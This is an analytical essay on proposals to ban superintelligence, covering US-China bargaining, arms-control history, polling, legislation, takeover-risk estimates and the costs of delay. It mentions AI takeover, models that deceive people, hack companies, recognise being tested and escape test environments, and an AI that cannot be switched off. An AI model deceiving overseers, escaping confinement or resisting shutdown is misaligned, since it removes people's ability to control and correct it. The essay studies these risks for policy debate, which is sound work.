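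Supporters of a ban think superintelligence would endanger the country that built it as well as everyone else, which would make building it alone less attractive than a mutual halt.

| The shared danger | China stops | China continues |
|---|---|---|
| **United States stops** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **United States continues** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China stops, the United States now does best by stopping too, so neither country has a reason to break a mutual halt. But if China continues, the United States still does better by continuing. Stopping alone wouldn't protect Americans from a Chinese superintelligence that escaped control, and if China did control it, the United States would have lost the race. A mutual halt and a mutual race are both stable, and which one happens depends on trust. If the scores are treated as amounts, each country should stop only if it thinks the other is more likely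 than not to do the same.

Yudkowsky and Soares go further in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, another part of their book's online supplement. They call AI development "a race to suicide", in which everybody dies unless everybody stops. A country that believed this would see nothing to gain from continuing, even if a rival did. They accept that a leader might be reckless enough to gamble if they saw a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone.

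Whether that gamble looks attractive depends on how a leader values the outcomes as well as on the odds, so two leaders who read the same safety report could have different incentives. Suppose a leader values winning alone at 100, a mutual halt at 70 and human extinction at 0. With a 5 per cent risk of extinction, building alone has an expected value of 95, so the leader would build. Stopping would be better only if the risk were above 30 per cent. If the leader instead values extinction at minus 1,000, the expected value of building alone falls to 45, and stopping is better at any risk above about 3 per cent.

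Yudkowsky and Soares point out that even North Korea, which broke international rules to get nuclear weapons, has never used them, because its leaders know that nobody would win a nuclear war. The example is less comforting than they suggest, because North Korea still built the weapons, and with superintelligence the building is the dangerous part. A government can choose for decades not to use a bomb, but it may not get that choice with a system that acts by itself.

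### What arms control shows

Thierer's examples of failed treaties suggest that great powers won't accept limits when a rival might gain an advantage. The longer record of treaties is more mixed, and the reasons each one held or failed are more useful than a count of successes.

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and its representative at the UN, Bernard Baruch, offered to give them up. Under his plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, and no country could use a veto to escape punishment for cheating. The United States would keep its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first, and it refused to give up its veto in a UN where the United States could usually outvote it. That December the UN's atomic energy commission backed the plan by ten votes to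 none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

The Baruch Plan failed largely because the Soviet Union, which was behind, would have had to stop first, admit inspectors and trust the United States to disarm later. A halt to AI development would also leave China behind, by 6 to 12 months on Amodei's estimate. But China already has strong AI companies, so it would be giving up less than the Soviet Union would have, and both countries could stop on the same day. MIRI's draft treaty also gives each of them the veto that Baruch wanted to abolish, which should make the treaty easier to sign but harder to enforce.

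The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, required much less of powerful countries. Five countries kept their nuclear weapons and promised only to negotiate "in good faith" on disarmament. The rest gave up the option of building them in return for help with nuclear energy, and many already had the protection of a nuclear-armed ally. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, but there are nine today.

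The treaty has held fairly well because the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep other countries out. The United States and China might agree just as readily to stop anyone else from building superintelligence. But a ban would also have to stop them, and the treaty gives little reason to expect that they would agree to that.

Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, adds that nuclear weapons are expensive to build and hard to hide, but it expects dangerous AI to be neither. Like Thierer's similar point about software, this applies more to copying a finished model than to training a new one.

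The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention is the most discouraging precedent for a ban on AI. It prohibits a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union was one of its three sponsors, yet it later employed tens of thousands of people in a secret biological weapons programme, much of it disguised as civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. A senior scientist who defected in 1989 described the programme to British intelligence, and Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

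AI research has the same weakness, because one laboratory can do both permitted and forbidden work, and an outsider can't easily tell them apart. Large training runs are easier to detect. The Soviet programme took a long time to expose, which is also a concern for plans that rely on informants. The Soviet Union cheated for well over a decade without gaining a decisive advantage over the West, but a government that secretly built a superintelligence might need much less time to gain one.

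Governments did better with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. It has 193 members and a permanent inspectorate, requires chemical companies to declare what they make, and restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that haven't joined. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017 and the United States in 2023. But Syria used chemical weapons after joining, and Britain accused Russia of poisoning a former spy with a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018.

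Inspections and trade restrictions helped the ban on chemical weapons succeed, and both could work with AI chips. But the ban also succeeded because modern armies had found chemical weapons clumsy and had better ways to fight, so they lost little by giving them up. Richard Nixon ended America's biological weapons programme in 1969, before there was a treaty against such weapons, for similar reasons.

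Great powers do accept limits on themselves, but mostly when they can do without what they give up. START is a partial exception, since the United States and the Soviet Union valued the missiles they agreed to cut, but each kept enough to destroy the other. A ban on superintelligence would leave neither side with any. To agree to one, leaders would have to think of superintelligence less as they think of missiles and more as they think of nerve gas, which they consider dangerous to its owner and of doubtful use.

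### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Chatham House thinks that neither the United States nor China could accept enforceable limits at present. It argues that the United States has no reason to constrain its AI industry through a treaty when it can regulate at home, and that China can't accept checks that give outsiders access to its companies' model weights and training methods.

The point about the United States seems too strong. American regulation doesn't affect the Chinese models that Bessent calls dangerous, but a treaty might. China's objection is more specific, and negotiators could partly address it with checks that don't reveal a model, such as counting chips or restricting the cables between them.

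The United States and China have at least begun to talk about AI. They held their first dialogue on it in September 2026, as part of trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led it. When Xi Jinping visited the White House later that month, he and Trump agreed to set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents to each other. The White House said the new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Axios, 2026). China described dialogue with the United States as an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026).

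Bessent gave more detail on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If American and Chinese testers used the same methods and both found that models were hiding their aims, the two leaders would have common evidence of a shared danger, which the supporters' version of the game requires.

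Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed that AI should never be "autonomous for major military actions". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentioned this. Xi said the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's account named no specific limits on military systems.

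Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, asks whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained this or how anyone would check compliance. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers more kinds of military action, but promising that people will give the orders doesn't limit how capable either country's AI may become.

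Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours and wants AI development to slow down, thinks export controls would strengthen America's position if it ever sought a treaty. The controls could also convince Beijing that a halt was another way to keep China behind, as Moscow suspected in 1946.

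Trump's remarks have been mixed. At the summit in Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and called AI "almost completely good", though with "some bad elements" that people had to watch. Afterwards he said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), an Epoch Times article. But he ruled out any that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", and repeated that whoever wins the race wins. He probably would not talk like this if he believed in the shared danger. Xi's position is harder to judge because he has said little in public about what human control would require.

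The US and Chinese governments scheduled the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, though it is unclear whether the meeting took place. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步該谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece published on 24 November, suggested that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

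### The UN and everyone else

AI dominated the opening week of the UN General Assembly in September 2026. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits, described the week in *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026). On Monday, the UN's scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling" after the attack on Hugging Face, and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. On Tuesday, the secretary-general, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing" in his farewell address. Emmanuel Macron of France and Alexander Stubb of Finland wanted stronger controls, but Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

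The next day Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council. They asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. None of these measures would prohibit anything. Any binding resolution would need the consent of the United States and China.

Other governments could act without waiting for the United States and China. Aguirre wants every country to shut its market to AI companies that can't meet basic safety requirements. If the European Union, Japan and India all did this, American developers would lose many customers. But Chatham House observes that most countries without frontier AI depend on the United States or China for it, and care more about access than strict rules. The EU has also softened its approach, under pressure from industry and for fear of an American backlash. Smaller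 powers face a version of the same dilemma, because a country that shut out the leading models would feel the loss immediately, while the benefit would depend on enough others doing the same.

### What voters want

Most Americans favour some restraint on AI. In 2025 Gallup asked about 3,000 adults whether the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly, and 80 per cent said yes. Wiblin reports that almost 80 per cent of Republicans take this view, and that 67 per cent of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly, while 2 per cent think it is advancing too slowly.

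These questions are about rules and speed, and a person could answer yes to Gallup while opposing a ban. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults was more relevant. But supporters of a permanent ban can't count all of the 64 per cent who wanted scientists to agree on safety first as allies, since many of them might accept superintelligence after that.

People can also hold an opinion without acting on it. In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British research group, reported a trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. The group then scored how willing they were to act on each harm. Environmental damage scored highest, at 100, and human extinction lowest, at 14. A legislator who ignores the risk of extinction may therefore lose very few votes, even if many voters are disappointed, which helps to explain why such large majorities have led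 to so little law.

### Congress and the veto

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026, according to AP's *Democrats win the US House and Senate*. Voters mainly complained about high prices, the war with Iran and corruption in government. Wiblin guesses that AI was the fourth or fifth most important cause of the backlash against Republicans, so the result is hardly a mandate for a ban, but it improves the chances that Sanders and Casar's bill will at least get a hearing when they revive it in January.

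Passing the bill is much harder. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, the tactic of blocking a bill by refusing to end debate. Trump has also promised to veto what the Democrats send him, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes.

The day after the election, The Indian Express' *US midterm election results 2026* (2026) reported that the Democrats and their independent allies had 54 Senate seats, with two races undecided. Wiblin later put the totals at 56 in the Senate and at least 250 in the House. On his figures, a bill that every Democrat supported would need 4 Republican senators to beat a filibuster. It would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives to override a veto. However, many Democrats may not want a permanent ban.

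Wiblin thinks 60 senators might well support some kind of AI bill, and names Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn as Republicans who have pushed for action. He doubts that two-thirds of Congress would yet support rules strong enough to slow the race. In the meantime, he suggests that Congress could:

- pass measures that both parties like, such as protecting model weights from theft;
- attach money for AI testing to spending bills that are difficult to veto;
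- reject nominees whose views on AI senators dislike;
- question company staff under oath.

None of the four would stop anyone from building superintelligence, but the hearings may be the most useful to the debate over a ban because they could reveal what the companies know about their own models.

An international ban depends on the president even more than a national one does. Congress can urge the president to negotiate with China but can't negotiate itself. A formal treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators voting. A president can make a less formal agreement alone, but the next president can drop it, as Trump did in 2018 with Barack Obama's nuclear deal with Iran. China's government would have to consider that risk before dismantling anything. Unless Trump changes his mind, the United States is unlikely to join a ban before his term ends in January 2029.

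### The British bill's prospects

Sobel's bill has even less chance of becoming law soon. The House of Commons sets aside only a few Fridays in each session for bills from ordinary MPs, and bills from MPs who won a ballot for time go first. If a bill comes up at the end of the day without having been debated, a single MP can block it by shouting "Object". The government opposes Sobel's bill and has the votes to defeat it if it is ever debated.

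The bill could still be useful to supporters if it made ministers defend their position or helped build a group of countries willing to propose a treaty. Britain can't settle the race between the United States and China, but a British ban would affect one of the leading developers, Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. The company might respond by moving the prohibited work to California.

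### Waiting for a crisis

Several observers who disagree about much else expect governments to act only after something goes badly wrong. Chatham House thinks lasting rules may come only when inaction is clearly worse than cooperation. Just Security points out that diplomats negotiated the IAEA while people were still feeling the effects of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that AI had produced nothing comparable.

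The attack on Hugging Face was a small test of this idea. Within about two months, the United States and China had agreed to warn each other of serious incidents, and Wiblin thinks the attack did much to build support in Congress. But neither country limited training in response. Wiblin guesses that only an event at least as shocking would change Trump's mind or produce a majority that could override him. Such an event might be an attack that shuts down essential services, or an AI that nobody can fully switch off.

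Anyone who thinks the world couldn't recover from a superintelligence's first serious failure can't rely on a crisis to make governments agree. A crisis would help only if a weaker system caused it, early enough for governments to respond, and if there was little doubt about the cause. If the United States blamed a Chinese model for the damage, or China an American one, the crisis might speed up the AI race.

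Laws written in a hurry also tend to be worse. Wiblin expects that after a severe shock, the typical legislator working on AI would know much less about it than those involved today, and that the public would want a simple message, probably "ban superintelligence". He therefore wants people to draft good legislation now. Legislators with only days to act would probably start from existing text, so the unclear definitions in the current American bill matter even though it is unlikely to pass in 2027.

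## Whether a ban would lower the total risk

Even if governments agreed, perhaps after a crisis, to make superintelligence illegal everywhere, the world might not be safer. A ban would remove one danger, at least for a time, but it could create others, and it would delay any benefits superintelligence might bring.

### What an agreement might be worth

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, has estimated how much a serious effort would reduce the chance of AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people. Under what he calls Plan D, roughly today's world, companies race while perhaps ten people inside each one try to put safety measures in place. He put the chance of takeover in that case at about 45 per cent. Under Plan A, countries reach a strong international agreement with real enforcement and slow down, and he put the chance at about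 7 per cent.

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes a detailed version of Plan A, and Greenblatt worked on it. In its scenario, a deal between the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Greenblatt now puts the chance of takeover under Plan A at about 19 per cent, because his earlier figure would require a nearly ideal version of the plan. This reduces the improvement over Plan D from 38 percentage points to 26.

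These are one researcher's judgements, and there are no past AI takeovers to check them against. Zvi notes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that Greenblatt ranked second among 413 entrants for the accuracy of his AI forecasts in 2025. That is a good reason to listen to him about what AI will soon be able to do, but a much weaker reason to trust his judgement on whether AI will take over.

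Some of the 26 points would also come from precautions that don't require a ban. A world that managed Plan A would have unusually careful leaders, and its companies would presumably take many precautions that today's companies know about but skip.

Plan A isn't a ban either, because it lets AI development continue slowly under joint supervision and ends with superintelligence. The AI Futures Project calls a complete halt Plan S. Its researchers sympathise with it, but think it would be unstable and hard to win support for. According to Zvi, Nate Soares of MIRI disagrees. He expects people who work on alignment with AI's help to settle on wrong answers, and thinks Plan A might be most useful if it produced evidence that persuaded leaders to switch to Plan S. Neither of Greenblatt's two numbers is for a shutdown, so they don't resolve this disagreement.

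### Chips that pile up during a halt

Hardware overhang is unused computing power that builds up during a halt and could allow a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the halt ends. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, an overview of a 2023 debate about pausing AI, explains that AI improves through both better methods and better chips. If a pause stops companies from training larger models but chips keep improving, companies can make several years of progress at once when the pause ends.

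Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who took part in that debate, estimated that the computing power a given sum buys doubles every 2.5 years. The same money would buy 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. She thinks sudden jumps account for almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment. When each model is only slightly more capable than the last, developers can see what went wrong and correct it, using models they already trust to help. After a large jump, they may not have time to make those corrections.

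Plan A would deliberately create a much larger overhang. It would halt most improvements in methods from about 2030 but let the number of chips grow, because a large model that reasons in readable text is probably easier to supervise than a smaller one that reasons in a form nobody can read. Tom Davidson examines the danger in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. Total computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. On the AI Futures Project's own estimate, each tenfold increase would make runaway self-improvement about five times faster. Self-improvement that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

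Under the plan, each side could destroy the other's computing power if the other cheated. American data centres would be in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and Chinese ones would be in Canada. The chips would also stop working unless the rival government kept sending them permission to run.

Davidson doubts that a government would carry out the threat. Fear of retaliation deters a nuclear attack, but here it would discourage a country from punishing a cheat, since the cheat would destroy that country's data centres in return. The punishment would also have to destroy chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them, which by then might be most of the physical economy. A president who had inherited the deal from a predecessor might well hesitate for a few days, which could be too long.

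Davidson would instead start by freezing the number of chips and letting methods improve slowly. If that proved too risky, governments could add chips later, whereas they would be very reluctant to destroy chips they had already built. The drawback is that a secret project can steal a method more easily than a data centre. He isn't sure which approach is safer, and still has some sympathy for Plan A.

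MIRI's draft treaty would be less exposed to this problem, because it restricts research as well as training and requires chips to be monitored. But it would leave the chips in place, so if the treaty broke down, its members could start large training runs immediately. A pause that covered only models would be the most exposed.

How much the overhang matters depends on how high the risk already was. Davidson points out that if rapid self-improvement is already 99 per cent likely to kill everyone, making it a hundred times faster can't add much to the risk. But someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent, and expects a shortage of computing power to prevent runaway self-improvement, should worry that a failed agreement would create the danger it was meant to avoid.

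### Safety research without stronger models

A ban is supposed to give people time to learn how to build superintelligence safely. Belrose doubts they would learn much, because she thinks alignment research needs strong models to work on. She points to the years before GPT-3's release in 2020, when researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study and relied mostly on theory. MIRI, which led much of that work, has since said that it failed. Progress came later, when companies had language models and trained them using people's ratings of their answers.

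She also thinks alignment is easier than ban supporters believe. Most children grow up reasonably kind, even though nobody can read or edit the connections in their brains. Developers can read and change every number in a model, and she argues that training would almost certainly weaken any secret plan to do harm.

This last step seems too confident. Training penalises whatever lowers a model's score, but a harmful intention that doesn't affect the model's behaviour during training doesn't lower its score. The intention might still disappear, because training tends to favour simpler solutions. The break-ins of 2026 also make it harder to accept her view that GPT-4 was about as well aligned as anyone could wish and that later models would be similar.

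Her point about evidence is better, but it has weakened since 2023. She was objecting to a freeze at the level of GPT-4. A ban that began in 2027 would leave researchers a great deal to study, because they would have models that deceive people, hack into companies and sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Researchers still couldn't study faults that appear only in more capable systems, unless a treaty like MIRI's made an exception for testing those systems.

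If theoretical work on alignment failed before and nobody may build the next model, supporters of a ban also have to explain who would solve alignment during it. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) reports that Yudkowsky and Soares have suggested genetically engineering a team of exceptionally intelligent people for the job. Those people would need about twenty years to grow up before they could start.

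Other participants in the 2023 debate accused Belrose of attacking a proposal nobody had made. They wanted national limits as a stopgap while governments negotiated permanent international rules, and they agreed that removing all the limits at once would be dangerous. She answered that calling a pause a stopgap doesn't ensure that governments will agree on international rules. She thought a partial pause would probably stay partial, and that politicians would fight over when to end it with little regard for the state of the research. She conceded that a general slowdown is harder to argue against than a moratorium, because the overhang would be less severe.

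### Who would carry on

Belrose expected illegal laboratories to appear in countries that paused, perhaps using rented computers abroad. She also expected the researchers who cared least about safety to move to countries that hadn't paused, or to work for foreign companies from home. Both would leave frontier research to less careful people.

A worldwide ban would close most of those routes, but some chips would escape it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, inspectors could track down about 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, puts the figure at about 99 per cent in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), and thinks a secret project couldn't keep up with the legal ones.

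Chips that inspectors miss would be a greater concern under a ban than under Plan A. Suppose the world has 20 million H100-equivalents and inspectors miss 1.5 per cent of them, or 300,000. Under Plan A, the legal stock grows a hundredfold by 2033, so the hidden chips would then be about one in 6,700 of the total. Under a ban, nobody may use the other chips for frontier training, so whoever controls even a third of the hidden ones could be running the world's most advanced AI project.

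Bostrom warns that governments might exempt national security work from a ban, which would move AI from companies into the armed forces. Military laboratories would probably be more secretive and more interested in destructive uses, and a general with exclusive control of the best AI would be well placed to stage a coup.

A tyrant could also use the monitoring. Belrose considers this risk serious enough to oppose even a global pause that worked, since a permanent world tyranny would be a catastrophe on the scale of extinction. But a race toward superintelligence could also end in tyranny, because the winner might be able to overpower everyone else. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement creates some authoritarian risk, but they think the present course creates more. This seems right as long as inspectors only need to watch large data centres, but it is less clear if training becomes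 cheap.

Scher and colleagues also concede that their agreement would mean giving up useful AI abilities and the American lead, might reveal sensitive information to inspectors, and would hurt the AI industry and financial markets. They would accept this because they consider the race more dangerous.

### What a year's delay costs

If superintelligence went well, it might cure most diseases and perhaps ageing. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people, or 0.75 per cent, die each year. If superintelligence would have prevented all of those deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to 60 million deaths. Cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save an expected 80 million of the people now alive. The delay would therefore save as many lives as it lost, in expectation, if it cut that chance by 0.75 percentage points.

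The answer depends on how long the delay lasts and how many deaths superintelligence would prevent. The table gives the cut in extinction risk, in percentage points, that would justify each delay.

| Deaths that superintelligence would prevent | One-year delay | Five-year delay | Ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.75 | 3.75 | 7.5 |
| Half | 0.38 | 1.88 | 3.75 |
| One in ten | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.75 |

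The top row overstates the benefit of superintelligence, because it assumes that cures reach every village on the day someone builds the system and ignores the chance that the system kills everyone. If that risk is 20 per cent, the cures have only an 80 per cent chance of arriving, and the break-even for one year falls from 0.75 to 0.6 points.

Counting years of life instead of deaths makes a delay easier still to justify, unless superintelligence also stops ageing. Suppose it cures diseases but people still grow old, so that a typical person who dies during the delay loses ten years of life. The average person would lose about forty years to extinction. A one-year delay would then break even if it lowered the risk of extinction by about 0.19 percentage points.

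On Greenblatt's current figures, a ten-year delay under Plan A passes easily, because it cuts the risk by 26 points and needs to cut it by only 7.5. A takeover wouldn't necessarily kill everyone, but the delay would still pass if only one takeover in three did. The result is different for someone who accepts the 5 per cent median that Bengio cites. Even if ten years of waiting removed that risk entirely, the cut would be only 5 points. That would be enough if superintelligence would have prevented half of the deaths during the delay, but not if it would have prevented all of them.

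### Bostrom's model

Nick Bostrom's paper extends this kind of calculation, counting only the interests of people already alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, since everyone alive today will otherwise die within decades, and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette.

His simplest model compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when

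(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent.

The threshold depends heavily on what superintelligence would achieve. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if it also made life twice as good. Bostrom also considers people who care less about the distant future. If each year of life counts for 3 per cent less than the year before, the 40 years are worth about 18 of today's years and the 1,400 only about 33, so the threshold in the simple model drops to 44 per cent.

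The 97 per cent is the level of risk at which average life expectancy stops rising. It doesn't mean Bostrom thinks people should accept such a risk, and he acknowledges that few would take a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. The calculation also applies only to a permanent ban, so a person who puts the risk at 30 per cent could reject such a ban by this reasoning and still want to wait ten years.

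Bostrom uses his other models to work out how long to wait before building superintelligence. Each year of waiting makes it safer, but some people die before they can benefit. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only while the risk is falling faster than people are dying. If safety improves very quickly, the wait can be short because the risk is soon low. If safety barely improves, waiting achieves little, except when the risk is so high that it is better never to build the system. The waits are longest when safety improves at a moderate rate, but Bostrom finds that most are still under ten years.

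One simplification biases these results toward building early. To give people an average of 40 more years of life, the models use an annual death rate of one in 40, or 2.5 per cent. The actual rate is 0.75 per cent, because much of the world is young and most deaths come late in life. Suppose the risk of extinction starts at 20 per cent and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. With no discount for the future, the model's optimal delay is about eight months at the 2.5 per cent death rate. At the actual rate, it is about ten years, even allowing for today's population getting older.

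Bostrom also thinks a pause would do the most good after developers have a system capable of becoming superintelligent but before they deploy it. Researchers could then study the real system, perhaps with its help. He expects this work to progress very rapidly for weeks or months and fairly fast for about another year, with diminishing returns after that. In many of his scenarios, the best policy is to build such a system quickly and then pause for months or a few years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some, it is even worth speeding up the system's development.

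In one version, he adds safety tests. A system with an 80 per cent chance of causing catastrophe passes a given test one time in five, and a system with a 10 per cent chance passes nine times in ten. The tests can identify a terrible system after a few attempts but can hardly distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. They help because developers can deploy sooner if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing.

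This plan is nearly the opposite of a ban that begins now, and it rests on two assumptions. The first is that the finished system will stay confined while people study it, although weaker models got out of their test environments in 2026. The second is that the company or government that owns the system will stop when it has the most to lose by stopping. If either assumption is wrong, everyone reaches the most dangerous point sooner, with no pause at the end.

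The statistician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. That description fits the paper's advice about the first stage better than its advice to pause before deployment. Bostrom says that no policy follows from his results alone, and he lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. One is that a pause might come too early, seem pointless, and leave people unwilling to pause again when it mattered.

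The best time to build also differs between people. An 85-year-old with cancer has little to lose from an early gamble and may not live to see a later one, while a healthy child can wait for better odds. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to people who are badly off, such as the old, the sick and the poor, therefore favours building sooner. But he accepts that some old people would prefer a later date because they care about their grandchildren's future.

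### Counting people not yet born

Extinction would also prevent all future people from being born. If humanity would otherwise go on to include another 800 billion people, a hundred times the present population, extinction would mean the loss of 808 billion lives instead of 8 billion. A one-year delay would still lose at most 60 million, so it would save more lives than it loses, on average, if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.007 percentage points, or one chance in 13,500. Almost any useful safety work would reduce the risk by that much.

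With stakes this large, the deaths during a delay hardly affect the result, but the chance that something else ends humanity in the meantime does. If nuclear war, engineered diseases and other dangers together carry a 0.02 per cent chance of extinction each year, and superintelligence would remove them, then a year's delay has to cut the risk from AI by more than 0.02 percentage points to lower the total risk. Bostrom notes that he showed in 2003 that very long delays can be best on this view if they make extinction less likely.

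The same reasoning counts against a permanent ban. If superintelligence could give many future generations far better lives, never building it would be an enormous loss, even though nobody would notice it. Bostrom fears that governments could keep extending a brief moratorium until it became permanent.

Philosophers disagree about whether failing to create a happy person is a loss. Bostrom left future people out of the calculations in his 2026 paper, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, he wrote that he would not argue that this view was correct, or that it was the one he would endorse overall. His short waiting times are therefore answers for people who care only about those already alive.

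### A ban that leaks and a country that stops alone

A global ban that everyone obeyed would avoid most of the added dangers, at least until it ended. Its success would depend on whether people used the time well and lifted the ban gradually. A ban that most people obeyed but a secret project broke could be worse than no ban, since the project would have few outside checks and strong reasons to hurry.

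The acceptable chance of a leak also depends on the starting risk. Suppose a ban that holds cuts the risk of catastrophe to a quarter of its original level, while a ban that leaks raises it halfway from the original level to 100 per cent. For someone who puts the original risk at 10 per cent, the ban raises the total risk if its chance of leaking is above 14 per cent. That threshold rises to 55 per cent for someone who starts at 45 per cent, and to 93 per cent for someone who starts at 90. These numbers are invented, but they help explain why MIRI is willing to try an agreement that more optimistic people think is too fragile.

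A ban can also work despite a leak, because inspectors may find a small hidden project before it has trained anything dangerous. Greenblatt thinks Plan A in particular would still do a lot of good if governments carried it out only partly or badly, because inspections and openness about research help by themselves. Davidson's overhang is an exception, because a plan that accumulates chips and then fails leaves people worse off than if they had never tried it.

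The case for a ban is weakest when one country stops alone. Scher and colleagues think an American pause might gain six months. That could be somewhat longer if Chinese developers had no new American models to learn from, but it would still be a small fraction of the decade in Plan A. If superintelligence would have prevented every death, a six-month delay would result in up to 30 million deaths, so it would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.38 percentage points to save as many lives, on average, as it loses.

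Six months of good safety work might manage that. But the pause would also change who reaches superintelligence first. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent if an American company gets there first and 25 per cent if a less careful rival does. If the pause makes the rival 20 percentage points more likely to get there first, it adds one percentage point to the risk, which the safety work must also offset. If Chinese developers are as careful as American ones, this added risk disappears, though Americans would still have reason to worry about what China's government would do with the technology.

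A country that stops alone also has to choose when to use up its lead. If Bostrom is right that safety work goes fastest once the most advanced system exists, a six-month pause in 2027 would be worth much less than one just before deployment. A country that had already used up its lead couldn't take that later pause without falling behind. An early American pause would make more sense if it helped persuade China to slow down too, as Lifland hopes.
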